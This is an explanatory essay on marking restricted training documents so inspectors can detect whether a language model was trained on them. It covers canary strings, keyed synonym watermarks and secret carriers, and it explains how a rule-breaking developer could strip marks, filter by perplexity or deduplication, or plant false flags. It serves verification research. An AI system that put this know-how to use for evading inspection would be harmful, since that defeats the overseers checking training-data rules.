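# Secret and public marks in training data, and whether a trainer who breaks the rules can filter them out

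## The controlled corpus, the mark and the trainer who wants neither to be seen

Developers seldom publish their training data, so the author or custodian of a text usually cannot find out whether a language model was trained on it. One way around this is to add a *mark*, a slight change or addition to the documents intended to leave a recognisable trace in a model trained on them. The owner marks the documents before anyone else receives them, for example by inserting a random string or preferring certain words to their synonyms, and later tests finished models for the trace.

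Much of the work on marks comes from disputes about ownership. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes marks for text whose owner might go to court, so human readers must not notice the mark and the test must formally control its rate of false accusations. The paper claims that its framework is the first to design data for detection before release, which seems overstated, since *Data Taggants* (2024) had already done much the same for image datasets.

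The tools also interest people who worry about dangerous knowledge. If a treaty or a regulator forbids training on certain documents, a mark might show that a developer trained on them anyway. But a developer who breaks such a rule has probably heard of marks, and large developers already run software that deletes unwanted text before training. If that software can remove the marks and leave the knowledge, an inspector looking for the marks will find nothing.

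### One restricted collection

In a hypothetical case, several governments agree that a collection of 20,000 technical documents (laboratory protocols, tables of measurements, internal reports) must stay out of the training data of every language model. Licensed researchers may read the documents, and with several hundred readers, a few copies will eventually leak. This collection is the *controlled corpus*. The authority that holds it marks the documents before handing them out. A *trainer* is any developer whose model falls under the agreement. An *inspector* may test each finished model by sending it prompts, and perhaps by reading the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations, but cannot see its training data.

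Language models take in and put out *tokens*, which are common words and fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of fifty thousand entries or more. In training, the model works through the text, predicts each token from the ones before it, and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) a little so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, the perplexity is

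$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity is 2 when the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 50,000 when it was guessing uniformly at random among 50,000 tokens. Ordinary prose scores low and a string of random characters scores very high. An inspector can therefore look for a strange string with a suspiciously low score, but a trainer can also remove high-scoring text before training starts.

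*Deduplication* removes repeated documents or passages from training data. Developers do it for reasons unrelated to marks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates and near-duplicates to reduce memorisation. But a mark that appears in the same form in many documents is itself a repeated passage, so deduplication may remove it too.

The *false-positive rate* of a test is the share of innocent models that it would wrongly accuse. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as striking as the observed one if the model is innocent. An inspector can calculate a p-value when the mark was chosen at random. Suppose the authority writes down a thousand random strings, picks one by lot and inserts only that one in the corpus. Later the inspector ranks all thousand by their perplexity under the model. If the model is innocent, the inserted string is equally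 likely to hold any rank, so it has a one in a hundred chance of being among the ten lowest. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) makes this argument, which requires only a fair draw and the assurance that the chosen string did not reach the model by another route. Without the draw, the inspector cannot calculate a comparable probability, because a document may have low perplexity either because the model trained on it or because the document is predictable. Even with the draw, an inspector who applied a 1% threshold to a hundred innocent models would on average accuse one of them, so an agreement with real penalties would need a much stricter threshold.

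### Three trainers

The compliant trainer wants to keep the corpus out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained language models from scratch on data from which it had removed documents flagged for proxy biothreat knowledge, meaning knowledge that stands in for the truly dangerous kind. A blocklist filter first checked every document and kept those that contained no prohibited term. The rest went to a machine-learning classifier or, in a simpler variant, were removed. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says it reused the filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to keep hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pre-training data for an open-weight model it released in 2025. Outsiders cannot verify this. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that she was partly motivated by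 the industry's repeated claim that nobody can document or scrutinise datasets of such size.

A trainer who follows the rules can still filter inaccurately. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the dataset among the difficulties of filtering. Such a trainer would therefore want a plain label on every document in the controlled corpus, such as a canary string (a fixed, unique string, usually published so that trainers can search for it), because a text search is cheaper and more reliable than using a classifier to identify dangerous documents.

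The *careless* trainer does not check whether its data contains the controlled corpus. It gathers text in bulk, runs the usual cleaning and trains. If the data includes a leaked copy of the corpus, the model learns from it, and learns the marks too unless the cleaning happens to remove them. This is the easiest of the guilty cases for the inspector, since nobody has tried to hide anything.

The *noncompliant* trainer uses the corpus for its knowledge but wants to leave no evidence of having done so. It knows that marks exist and may know in general how they work, but not the random choices behind a particular one. *Data Taggants* addresses this kind of trainer by requiring alterations too subtle for a dishonest user to remove easily. How hard this trainer will try depends on who it is. A company trying to avoid a licence fee will give up sooner than a government seeking a weapon, and Scher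 and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that attempts to cheat on a treaty come from well-resourced states.

The trainer also does not need to put the corpus into its main training run. At 5,000 tokens each, 20,000 documents come to 100 million tokens, which is 0.01% of one trillion, and large models train on several trillion. The trainer can build a clean model openly and then train it on the corpus in a short extra round, known as fine-tuning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the same difficulty for inspectors. Its methods should be able to verify a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data, but may not be able to verify a rule covering all of it, because a small amount of computing would be enough to break that rule.

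There is some evidence that the late addition works. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants). Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that some of them then fine-tuned the model on sequences from human-infecting viruses, and that its perplexity fell on other such sequences it had not been trained on. Monitoring of big computing clusters could easily miss such a small fine-tuning run. A test of the finished model might catch it, which is probably the best argument for including marks in an agreement.

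### Dropping a document and stripping a mark

Suppose every document in the controlled corpus carries its mark in the last line. The compliant trainer's software finds that line and discards the whole document, so the model never learns what it contains. The noncompliant trainer's software might differ by a single setting. It finds the same line but deletes only that line, so the model learns the rest of the document without the mark that would be evidence of its use.

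Ordinary data preparation includes both operations. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes automated filters that ran over the model's corpus to "detect, remove, or redact" content and scrubbed sensitive personal information from all of the pre-training data. This protects people's privacy, but a step that removes anything resembling a phone number or account number will also remove a mark that resembles one. A careless trainer can therefore strip marks without knowing they exist, and an inspector can infer almost nothing about a trainer's intent from the fact that the trainer has a redaction tool.

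The distinction affects how an authority should word its rule. If the agreement demanded that no model show a trace of the mark, the easiest way to obey it would be to strip out the mark. The rule has to ban training on the documents and treat the mark only as evidence that someone did.

It also limits what a test can establish. A negative result fits a trainer that never had the corpus, one that dropped it, one that stripped the marks successfully, and one whose model failed to pick them up. Leaving aside the calculated chance of error, a positive result means that marked text reached the model, but it doesn't show how. A compliant trainer that filtered out 19,990 documents and missed ten could test positive, as could one that dropped the whole collection but trained on a website that had copied long passages from it. To tell these trainers from a noncompliant one, the inspector would need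 evidence besides the model, such as the trainer's records of what its filters did.

Suppose an authority can place only one mark in its corpus. An easily found mark helps compliant trainers exclude the corpus, but it makes it just as easy for noncompliant trainers to remove the mark. A mark that is hard to find is harder to remove, but it doesn't help compliant trainers recognise the documents they want to avoid. The authority can instead use two marks, an open label for trainers who want to obey and a hidden mark for those who remove the label. This makes the noncompliant trainer's job harder, provided that the hidden mark is difficult to find.

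### Who has proposed to mark dangerous data

Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 survey of verification methods considers an agreement between countries to keep certain knowledge out of their models by filtering it from the training data. They judge this moderately easy to do and harder to verify, and suggest checking by re-running parts of the training, which requires deep access to another country's computing. They also warn that advanced systems may arrive at the knowledge without training on it explicitly, and that the countries would have to define the dangerous knowledge beforehand, which could spread it.

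Marks entered the policy discussion at about the same time. By December 2024, data governance researchers were recommending that data producers use canary tokens to detect unauthorised use, along with automated filtering, compulsory reporting on datasets and better security for them. They started from the premise that data are easy to copy and that owners often cannot keep others from using them.

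Bloomfield and colleagues propose the most detailed scheme since then, sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by what a model might learn from them. Level 0 covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. Level 4 covers data on virus variants with enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion. Watermarking, or embedding hidden identifiers so that officials can trace leaked or misused data to their source, begins at level 2. Level 3 adds sophisticated honeytokens, fake records that raise an alarm when someone accesses them. Data at levels 3 and 4 would also stay inside secure computing environments, where approved researchers run their code on the data and take out only checked results. Watermarks would therefore be most useful at level 2, where users can still take the files away.

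They ask that a watermark survive attempts to erase it, be hard to plant as a false flag, and not degrade the data. They concede that keeping a watermark intact through edits, synthesis or laboratory work is currently a technical challenge. False flags are a serious worry for any inspector, because someone who knows the mark could scatter it over ordinary web pages, and the models of innocent trainers would then test positive.

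They mostly describe a mark that identifies a file. In one of their examples, the owner of a DNA file swaps some three-letter codes for others that stand for the same amino acid, which leaves the protein unchanged. If the file turns up on the wrong server, the pattern of swaps shows where it came from. An inspector who sees only a model trained on the file needs the model to show the pattern too, and they offer no evidence on whether it would.

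Their rules would apply only to newly created data, and marks have the same limit, because an authority cannot mark copies it no longer controls. Controls of this general kind have fairly broad support. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would govern a narrow band of biological data much as hospitals and others handle sensitive health records. Other 2026 proposals go no further than excluding data and restricting access to it. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological questions, recommends that developers remove its most hazardous tier from pre-training data and refuse it to everyone except researchers checking that the removal worked. That exception allows for inspection but does not provide for marks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a call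 for tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse, along with the standard objection that restrictions on public data may slow science.

Someone also has to decide which documents belong in the corpus. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 biology preprints for terms from official control lists and found 2,361 that matched. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, score the 1,000 most recent of these on 17 criteria, and it flagged 232. The scores were not very stable. On a standard measure of agreement between repeated runs, GPT-4.1 reached the level for tentative conclusions on eight of the 17 criteria and the level for reliable ones on none. If a rule banned a topic, every accusation would be subject to this uncertainty. Banning a fixed list of documents, as in the case of the 20,000, avoids most of it but misses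 the same knowledge when it is worded differently.

All of these schemes assume that withholding data from a model also withholds capabilities. The evidence from biology is encouraging but thin. Bloomfield and colleagues cite Evo 2, which did poorly at predicting the fitness of human-infecting viruses after its developers left out the relevant genomes, and ESM3, a protein model that did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when trained without viral proteins. For general-purpose models, *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that filtering works better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports doubts from experts, who note that biological design methods often rely on unrelated or widely accessible data. Bloomfield and colleagues also admit that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without the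 laboratory measurements that their higher levels are meant to protect.

If the doubters are right about a particular corpus, a trainer gains little by stealing it, so there is little for a mark to protect. If they are wrong, the corpus is valuable enough that a noncompliant trainer will spend heavily on cleaning it. The marks that matter most will therefore face the most determined filtering, by people who may well have read the papers that explain how marks work.

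## What in a marking scheme can be kept secret

The authority that marks a corpus may hide up to four things from a noncompliant trainer, even one who has read the research on marks: the marking method, the key, the list of marked documents, and the fact that any documents are marked at all. Each can leak separately, and some leaks help the trainer much more than others.

### What the trainer gains from each leak

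In the earlier example of 20,000 technical documents, the authority could mark 2,000 of them with a simple scheme. It lists 3,000 pairs of synonyms, and a key of 256 random bits determines which word of each pair is preferred. A program then inserts the preferred word wherever either would fit. A model trained on these documents should be slightly more likely to use the preferred words, and the inspector, who holds the key, can test for that bias.

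In the mildest leak, a licensed reader tells the trainer only that the corpus contains marks. The trainer doesn't know what to look for, but it may pay for cleaning that it would otherwise have skipped, or decide that the corpus isn't worth the risk, which would suit the authority. *Steganography Security* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2018) contrasts watermarking with steganography, the practice of hiding that a message exists. In the standard example, two prisoners plan an escape by exchanging innocent-looking pictures, which a warden inspects. Once the warden notices that a picture contains a message, their plan has failed. A watermark can still work after people learn that it exists, and some copyright owners announce theirs in advance.

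The list of marked documents is far more useful to the trainer. With it, the trainer can drop those 2,000 documents and train on the other 18,000. This removes all the evidence, and the trainer doesn't need to know what the marks were. The authority could prevent this by marking all 20,000 documents, because dropping every document on the list would then mean obeying the rule. That doesn't work for every kind of mark. Planting a false measurement in every laboratory report, for example, would ruin the reports for licensed readers.

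If only the method leaks, the trainer knows that synonyms carry the mark and can direct its filter at word choice. It can't tell which words the key prefers or which documents contain them, so it would have to change the synonyms in all 20,000 documents. Some of those changes could damage the text, since "warm" and "heat" are not always interchangeable in a laboratory protocol. The trainer also can't check whether it has changed enough, because the test requires the key. The leak therefore helps the trainer, but how much depends on how freely it can alter the text without losing the knowledge in it.

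The key is useless without the marking method, but in practice keeping the method secret gives little protection once the trainer has the 256-bit key. There are a limited number of published ways of marking text, and the trainer can try the key with each. Under the right method, the wording of the 2,000 marked documents will match the key much more often than chance would predict, so the trainer can identify them. It can also write new text that favours the same words, which will then be wrongly flagged as marked. If the mark is a secret string, the trainer doesn't need to guess the method, because the string is itself the key and a text search finds every copy.

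### Kerckhoffs and the open method

The usual advice is to design a scheme so that only the key has to stay secret, and it is older than computing. Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six conditions for a cipher that an army could rely on in the field. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that correspondents must be able to pass on the key and remember it without written notes, and to change it whenever they like.

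His reasons were practical. A few people who exchange letters for a while can get by with many ingenious tricks, he wrote, but an army needs one method that will serve all its commanders indefinitely. By secrecy he meant secrecy of a system's material part (its tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices), not its key. If too many people hold this material, the enemy may capture it in any battle one of them fights in, even if nobody is corrupt. An army could therefore issue a secret system to few people beyond its commanders-in-chief. Kerckhoffs considered this the main defect of the ciphers of his day.

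Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put the principle more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system." *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a page on a Tel Aviv University site, treats the two statements as one rule, that security should depend on the secrecy of the key, not of the method.

Ke and colleagues give the modern version of the argument. An organisation that relies on a secret algorithm has to guard its software, hardware and staff. After a leak it has to replace the algorithm and perhaps retrain the staff, while an organisation that relies on a key only needs a new key. Outsiders also can't analyse a secret algorithm, so nobody can show that it is secure. Ke and colleagues also warn against treating a procedural detail as a key. For example, if an authority always hides its mark in the seventh paragraph, the inspector needs the number seven to find it, but a trainer can try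 every paragraph. A proper key comes from a random number generator and has far too many possible values to try them all.

Much of this carries over to marks. The authority has to share its method with the staff who mark the documents and with inspectors from several governments, so the method will probably get out. But the argument that a lost key can be replaced mostly fails for marks. An army can protect its next message by choosing a new key, whereas the authority can re-mark only the documents it still holds, and the copies it has already handed out keep the old mark. Even for armies, Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys a deceptive advantage and said it would be wrong to count on it through a long campaign.

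### Ruining a mark without reading it

A deeper difference between ciphers and marks is that a trainer can defeat a mark by cutting it out of the document. A cipher protects the content of a message, so an eavesdropper who wants to break it needs the key or some other route to that content. Knowing where the message is doesn't help, and cutting the telegraph wire stops the message without breaking the cipher.

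In *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography*, Cox, Doërr and Furon (2006) treat marking as a form of communication, whose first job is to deliver a signal through a channel that an opponent may be trying to jam. Encrypting the message in a mark stops outsiders from reading it or composing messages of their own, but Cox, Doërr and Furon call encryption "absolutely useless" against removal of the mark.

Even if the mark in the last line of each document were a perfectly encrypted serial number, the trainer could still delete the line. So the *carrier*, the place or pattern in the data that holds the mark, has to be secret too.

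A trainer doesn't even need to know the carrier exactly. Cox and colleagues work this out for spread-spectrum marks, an older technique for pictures and sound in which the owner adds a faint pattern of *n* pluses and minuses. The pattern is the key. With a cipher, a key that is wrong in a single bit is useless. With these marks, an earlier study had found that an estimate with a correlation of 0.4 to the true pattern was enough to remove the mark and still leave a good-looking picture. That means getting 70% of the signs right, where guessing gets about half. Cox and colleagues calculate that one random guess does this well with probability

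$$P \approx 2^{-0.12n}$$

compared with about 2⁻ⁿ for guessing a cipher key of the same length. By this approximation, a pattern of 256 signs gives about 31 bits of protection, or one chance in roughly two billion per guess, which is within reach of an ordinary computer. Bas and Furon (2012), in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, later built a measure on the same idea. Their effective key length depends on the probability of guessing any key that is equivalent to the original.

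These figures are for pictures and sound, and I would not carry them over to text directly.

A trainer guessing at a mark in text has no detector to confirm a guess, but the guesses can be informed. Cox and colleagues point out that marked works leak information about the key, at least in spread-spectrum schemes and one other family, and the trainer may hold thousands of documents marked with the same key.

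Spread-spectrum marks borrow a technique from military radio. In frequency hopping, the sender splits each bit of a message into weak pieces and sends them over different frequency bands, in a pseudo-random order that the receiver also knows. The method is public, but a secret key determines the order of the bands. An enemy who understands the method but doesn't know the order would have to jam every band at once, which would take an impractical amount of power. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the equivalent in marking a *keyed carrier*, a signal whose form depends on the key.

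A marking scheme can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still hide the carrier if the key determines the carrier as well as the message. The synonym scheme does this only partly, because the key determines the preferred words but anyone who knows the method knows that the mark is in the synonyms. The authority could also use the key to pick the 2,000 documents, so that there would be no separate list to steal.

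### Keyed schemes that leave the carrier open

A scheme can have a strong key and still fail this test. In *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) find this flaw in two well-known schemes for AI-generated images. The image generators they study turn a block of random numbers, the seed, into a picture. A seed-based mark changes how the generator draws the seed, and the detector runs the process backwards to estimate the seed from the picture.

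In their scenario, a company gives each user an identity number and marks every image with the number of the user who requested it. An attacker, Eve, knows the whole system except the key. She has some images made by another user, Camille, and wants to produce new ones that the company will attribute to Camille. The two schemes, Gaussian-Shading and one based on pseudorandom codes, use cryptography to hide the identity number, but they write the codeword (the message after encryption and error correction) into the signs of the seed, where anyone who can estimate the seed can read it. Eve copies Camille's codeword into a new image without learning what it means. Gesny and Giboulot conclude that "the codeword carrier needs to be secret".

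They measure this with a *security ratio*, written η. If the seed contains *L* numbers, and an attacker needs at least *N* marked images to estimate the key well enough to beat random guessing, then

$$N = \eta L$$

For one of the image models they test, *L* is 8,192, so a scheme with a ratio of 1 would resist the attack until the attacker had 8,192 marked images. An attacker can break Gaussian-Shading and the pseudorandom-code scheme with a single image. In the scheme that Gesny and Giboulot propose, the key is a secret rotation of the seed. An attacker can look for directions in which marked seeds vary more or less than ordinary noise does, but at some settings there are none, and the ratio is infinite. An infinite ratio means security only against the specified attack, since the definition always refers to a particular way of estimating the key.

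Eve wants to forge a mark, but the noncompliant trainer wants to destroy one, so Cox and colleagues are the better source on removal. Both arguments still involve the carrier, because someone who can find where the codeword is written can usually overwrite it.

### Whether a private detector can replace the key

Many recent marks for pictures and sound have no key. Their designers train two neural networks together, one to insert the mark and the other to find it after compression, cropping and similar changes. Fernandez (2025) suggests in the doctoral thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* that the weights of the second network can be seen as the secret key. If they stay private, outsiders can't read the mark or test whether an attempt to remove it has worked.

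There are good reasons to keep the detector secret in the case of the controlled corpus. The inspector would announce only verdicts, so a noncompliant trainer could not practise against the detector. The alternative is a mark that anyone can read and nobody can remove, which has been hard to find. Cox and colleagues knew of no practical example in 2006 and no proof that one was possible, and Fernandez still describes secure and robust public marks as very scarce.

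A private detector without a key is security through obscurity, protection that lasts only until someone finds out how it works. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, contrasts this sharply with the rule of Kerckhoffs and Shannon. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the detector network is closer to the tables and machines than to the key. Every inspector who runs the test independently needs a copy, and replacing the network means training a new pair and marking the documents again.

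In *Position*, a paper on marks for three-dimensional models, Deng, Nakra and Wu (2026) ask designers to state exactly what they assume an attacker has. Their list includes the original work, the marked copy, the program that inserts the mark, the detector, permission to query the detector, and the key. In the most demanding case, the attacker has everything except the original and the key. An attacker with the detector can adjust a copy until the detector misses the mark, or make a copy that implicates an innocent person. Deng and colleagues conclude that the key must remain the "root of trust", so that having the detector isn't enough to evade it reliably. They would also limit queries to authenticated users, because an attacker can learn from a private detector's answers. Of the six existing methods they compare, four have public detectors.

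Those arguments assume a detector that leaks or answers too many queries. Tarhini, Noirault and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Watermarking*, studied a single marked image and then removed a keyless mark from most of their test images, without any access to the detector. This result is more damaging to the private-detector view, because keeping the detector private hides the test but not the marked documents, which the trainer has. The experiment covered one image scheme, and a keyless mark in text might be harder to spot. Still, an authority that relied on a private detector would have to assume that its documents don't reveal the pattern, and it would have no key to vary the pattern between corpora.

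### Which secrets each kind of mark needs

Text marks differ in how many of the four secrets they need. A public canary string needs none, because it is meant to be found. Marks in the choice of words need a secret key, and also a secret list of the marked documents if the authority leaves some unmarked. The method can be public, but the trainer then learns what to rewrite.

With invented facts, the key is the knowledge of which facts are false. With planted associations, which teach a model to answer a certain prompt in a certain way, the key is the prompt and its answer. Both usually appear in a small number of documents that a trainer could drop with little loss, so the list of those documents should always be secret too. Random strings require the most secrecy, because a trainer who suspects they are there can filter them out by perplexity without knowing what they are.

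The entries below are judgments from how each mark works, for a noncompliant trainer who has the documents.

| Mark | Must the method stay secret? | The key? | Which documents are marked? | That any are marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public canary string | No | No key | No | No |
| Synonyms chosen by a key | No | Yes | If some are unmarked | No |
| Text written with a green list (words that a key favours at each position) | No | Yes | If some are unmarked | No |
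| Invented facts | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planted associations | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Secret random strings | Yes | Yes | If some are unmarked | Yes |

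## Public canary strings and the trainer who cuts them out

The best-known canary string comes from BIG-bench, a benchmark published in 2022. A benchmark is a collection of test tasks that researchers use to compare language models. The comparison is unreliable if a model was trained on the tasks, because it may score well by remembering the answers. BIG-bench is public and developers gather much of their training text from the internet, so the tasks were likely to end up in training data unless developers deliberately excluded them.

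The string is a unique sequence of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). According to *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), every BIG-bench file contains it so that trainers can check for it and exclude the file. The plan also covered pages that only discuss the benchmark, according to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on an online forum. Other benchmarks then adopted their own strings, many of which contained the whole BIG-bench string so that a trainer who searched only for the original would drop the newer benchmarks too. People who wrote blog posts about testing models also pasted in the BIG-bench string.

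jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) compares the string to EICAR and GTUBE, two harmless pieces of text that antivirus programs and spam filters treat as if they were a virus and a junk email. Those work because the makers of the scanners agreed to react to them. The BIG-bench string depends on the same kind of agreement among trainers.

### Why the string needs a willing trainer

The agreement failed early. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that portions of BIG-bench had been "inadvertently mixed into the training set", and it left the benchmark out of its reported results. Roberts and colleagues say the strategy failed partly because it needs trainers to know about the string and comply, and nobody enforces it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, adds that the string won't work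 against a developer who wants to train on the test data to raise its scores.

Most people who worked on the problem did not consider dishonest developers. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) explicitly assumes "sincere actors" who all want to keep test data out of training, and leaves research on dishonest ones to others. It recommends that benchmark authors upload test data in an encrypted archive and publish the password next to it. This stops web-scraping software from reading the text, while anyone who wants the data can still open the file.

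Encryption protects data even if the trainer does nothing, whereas a canary string has no effect until somebody searches for it. The authority in charge of the 20,000 controlled documents could also encrypt them, and a leaked archive would then be fairly safe from careless trainers. Encryption would not help once a licensed reader had opened the archive and leaked the plain text.

A dishonest trainer can search for the public canary string just as a compliant one would, but delete the string instead of the document, then search again to confirm that no copies of the string remain. The string can even help a trainer find the controlled corpus, since one search through a large collection of web text would turn up every leaked copy that still carries it.

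### Models that recite the string

A string of 32 hexadecimal digits, a common length for canary identifiers, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. So a model that produces the right one without looking it up was trained on text that contained it.

GPT-4 is the best-documented case because OpenAI had already admitted the leak. jmason.ie relays a 2024 finding that GPT-4-base, the model before it was trained as a chat assistant, could reproduce the string, as could Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers also tried GPT-4-base on 19 benchmark tasks, and for four of them it perfectly recalled large portions of the code.

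Another tester got the correct string from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the third prompt. On Meta's own site, the model ran a web search before answering, so the tester switched to another site, hoping the model had no search tool there. The tester also tried GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which made up a string that matched nothing on the web. An inspector therefore has to compare any answer with the real string and make sure the model can't search for it.

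Newer models have done the same. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro outputs the string reliably, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, have also output it. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 were both released in November 2025. These informal checks include no models released in 2026, so they don't show whether those models can still reproduce the string.

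The post on Gemini 3 argues that, because the model recited the string, Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. That is possible, but the recital doesn't prove it, because the string also appears in blog posts about testing models and in forum threads about the string itself, some of them started because an earlier model recited it. A developer could exclude every BIG-bench file and still train on one of those pages.

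A model's recital of a canary string is better evidence about the developer's filter. A filter that dropped every document containing the string would have dropped the pages discussing it too, so the developer probably didn't filter on the string, or used a filter with gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 appears to be an exception. In its system card (a long document on the model's testing and safety), Anthropic says that it dropped documents containing either the BIG-bench string or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center, a research group. Yet the model reportedly recites the BIG-bench string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* calls the case mysterious and concludes that Anthropic's public statements aren't enough to reconstruct what happened. One guess is that some page had a space or line break in the middle of the string, so an exact search missed it.

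The rank test described earlier fails for a published string because the string can reach a model by many routes besides the controlled documents, including web pages where someone has planted it to create false evidence of a violation. This is a serious weakness for an inspector.

A model's recital of the documents themselves is stronger evidence than its recital of the canary string. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, checked 20 benchmarks and found that some base models reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were absent from their input. When they gave no credit for those leaked items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. So the leaked text was affecting what the models could do, which is what an authority worries about with controlled documents. Recital of the string can't show that effect. The GPT-4-base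 result also goes beyond recital of the string, but only for four tasks. For the other 15, the string alone would not have shown an inspector whether the model had learnt them.

A model's failure to reproduce a canary string proves little about whether it was trained on the marked data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that outsiders cannot verify that a closed model's training data was free of the test items by questioning the model. They suggest letting whoever reports a score enter "unknown".

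### Filtering by content instead of by string

Google apparently doesn't filter on the string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* cites confirmation from Dave Orr, who had commented online on Google's practice. According to *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, he said Google instead searches its data for the contents of the benchmarks.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* calls Google's approach weaker than filtering by canary string, because it would let through benchmarks that Google didn't think to exclude, transcripts of models working through test problems, and a discussion among ornithologists about a benchmark question on hummingbirds. A commenter who claims direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's approach is stronger, because it catches any text that includes a benchmark question, with or without a canary string. If so, it should also catch the transcripts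 and the ornithologists' discussion. The reply seems right about benchmarks on Google's list, but Google can't search for the contents of a benchmark it has forgotten or never heard of. The commenter would have used both methods.

Anthropic used both kinds of filter for Claude Opus 4.5. One dropped documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. The other split every document into overlapping runs of 20 tokens and dropped it if more than 40% of the runs also occurred in a benchmark. A document of 500 tokens has 481 such runs, so at least 193 must match for the filter to drop it. Changing one token alters up to 20 runs, so about fifteen well-spaced changes would get an exact copy past the filter. People make that many changes without trying when they retell a question.

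Reworded questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, still got into the training data, along with official solutions and answers written by other models. Anthropic noticed after the model ended one solution by adding 27,903 to 32,768 and writing 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic advised benchmark authors to attach canary strings and asked people who publish models' answers to do the same.

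Content filters are harder to apply to controlled documents than to benchmarks. A developer can search for a benchmark's text because it has the benchmark, but an authority that wants to keep 20,000 documents out of circulation can't send them to every developer. It could instead send fingerprints, numbers calculated from short passages, which would let a developer recognise a copy without being able to read the original. Matching would still miss reworded text, which can keep most of the important content. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which rephrased test questions got past filters of this kind, and training on them raised a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, to GPT-4's level of performance.

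A classifier that judges the subject of a text can work without the canary string or the original documents. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes using a classifier to remove potentially harmful text from pre-training data, then training models from scratch on the rest. At a medium model size, the score on a test of harmful capabilities fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where random guessing gives 25%. The effect was modest, removing a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points), and scores on standard tests did not drop significantly.

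Content filtering can also make a model's recital of a canary string misleading. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents, because tokens differ in how much they influence what a model can do. If a compliant trainer used such a filter on a leaked controlled document, the filter might cut the dangerous passages and keep the harmless rest, including the canary string in the last line. The model could then recite the string without having learnt the knowledge the rule was meant to protect.

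### The string on the controlled documents

A compliant trainer can use one text search to exclude every copy of the 20,000 documents that still carries the string. The search won't find excerpts copied without the last line, translations, or ordinary journal articles that report the same findings. Angulo and colleagues make a similar distinction for benchmarks. One of their sample records lists an embedded canary string as a control on leaks of the test items, but lists the published case reports behind those items as uncontrolled.

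A careless trainer's model may recite the canary string and so reveal that its training data deserves a closer look. But a careless trainer can also lose the string by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses a mistake that could have had this effect. The developers' software was supposed to exclude benchmarks, but it chose data by the names of the files' subsets. GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, has a single subset labelled "train", so the software took in the whole test. The questions reached the model as heavily diluted paraphrases, and the developers, who were tracking benchmark scores during training, saw only slow gains that looked like real improvement. Outsiders found the problem by inspecting the data, without using a canary string. If the original file had carried one, paraphrasing would probably have removed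 it, and questioning the model about the string would have found nothing.

Deduplication may also remove the string, as it may remove any repeated mark. Adding a different serial number to each copy, the way later benchmarks extended the BIG-bench string, doesn't prevent this, because the shared part still repeats.

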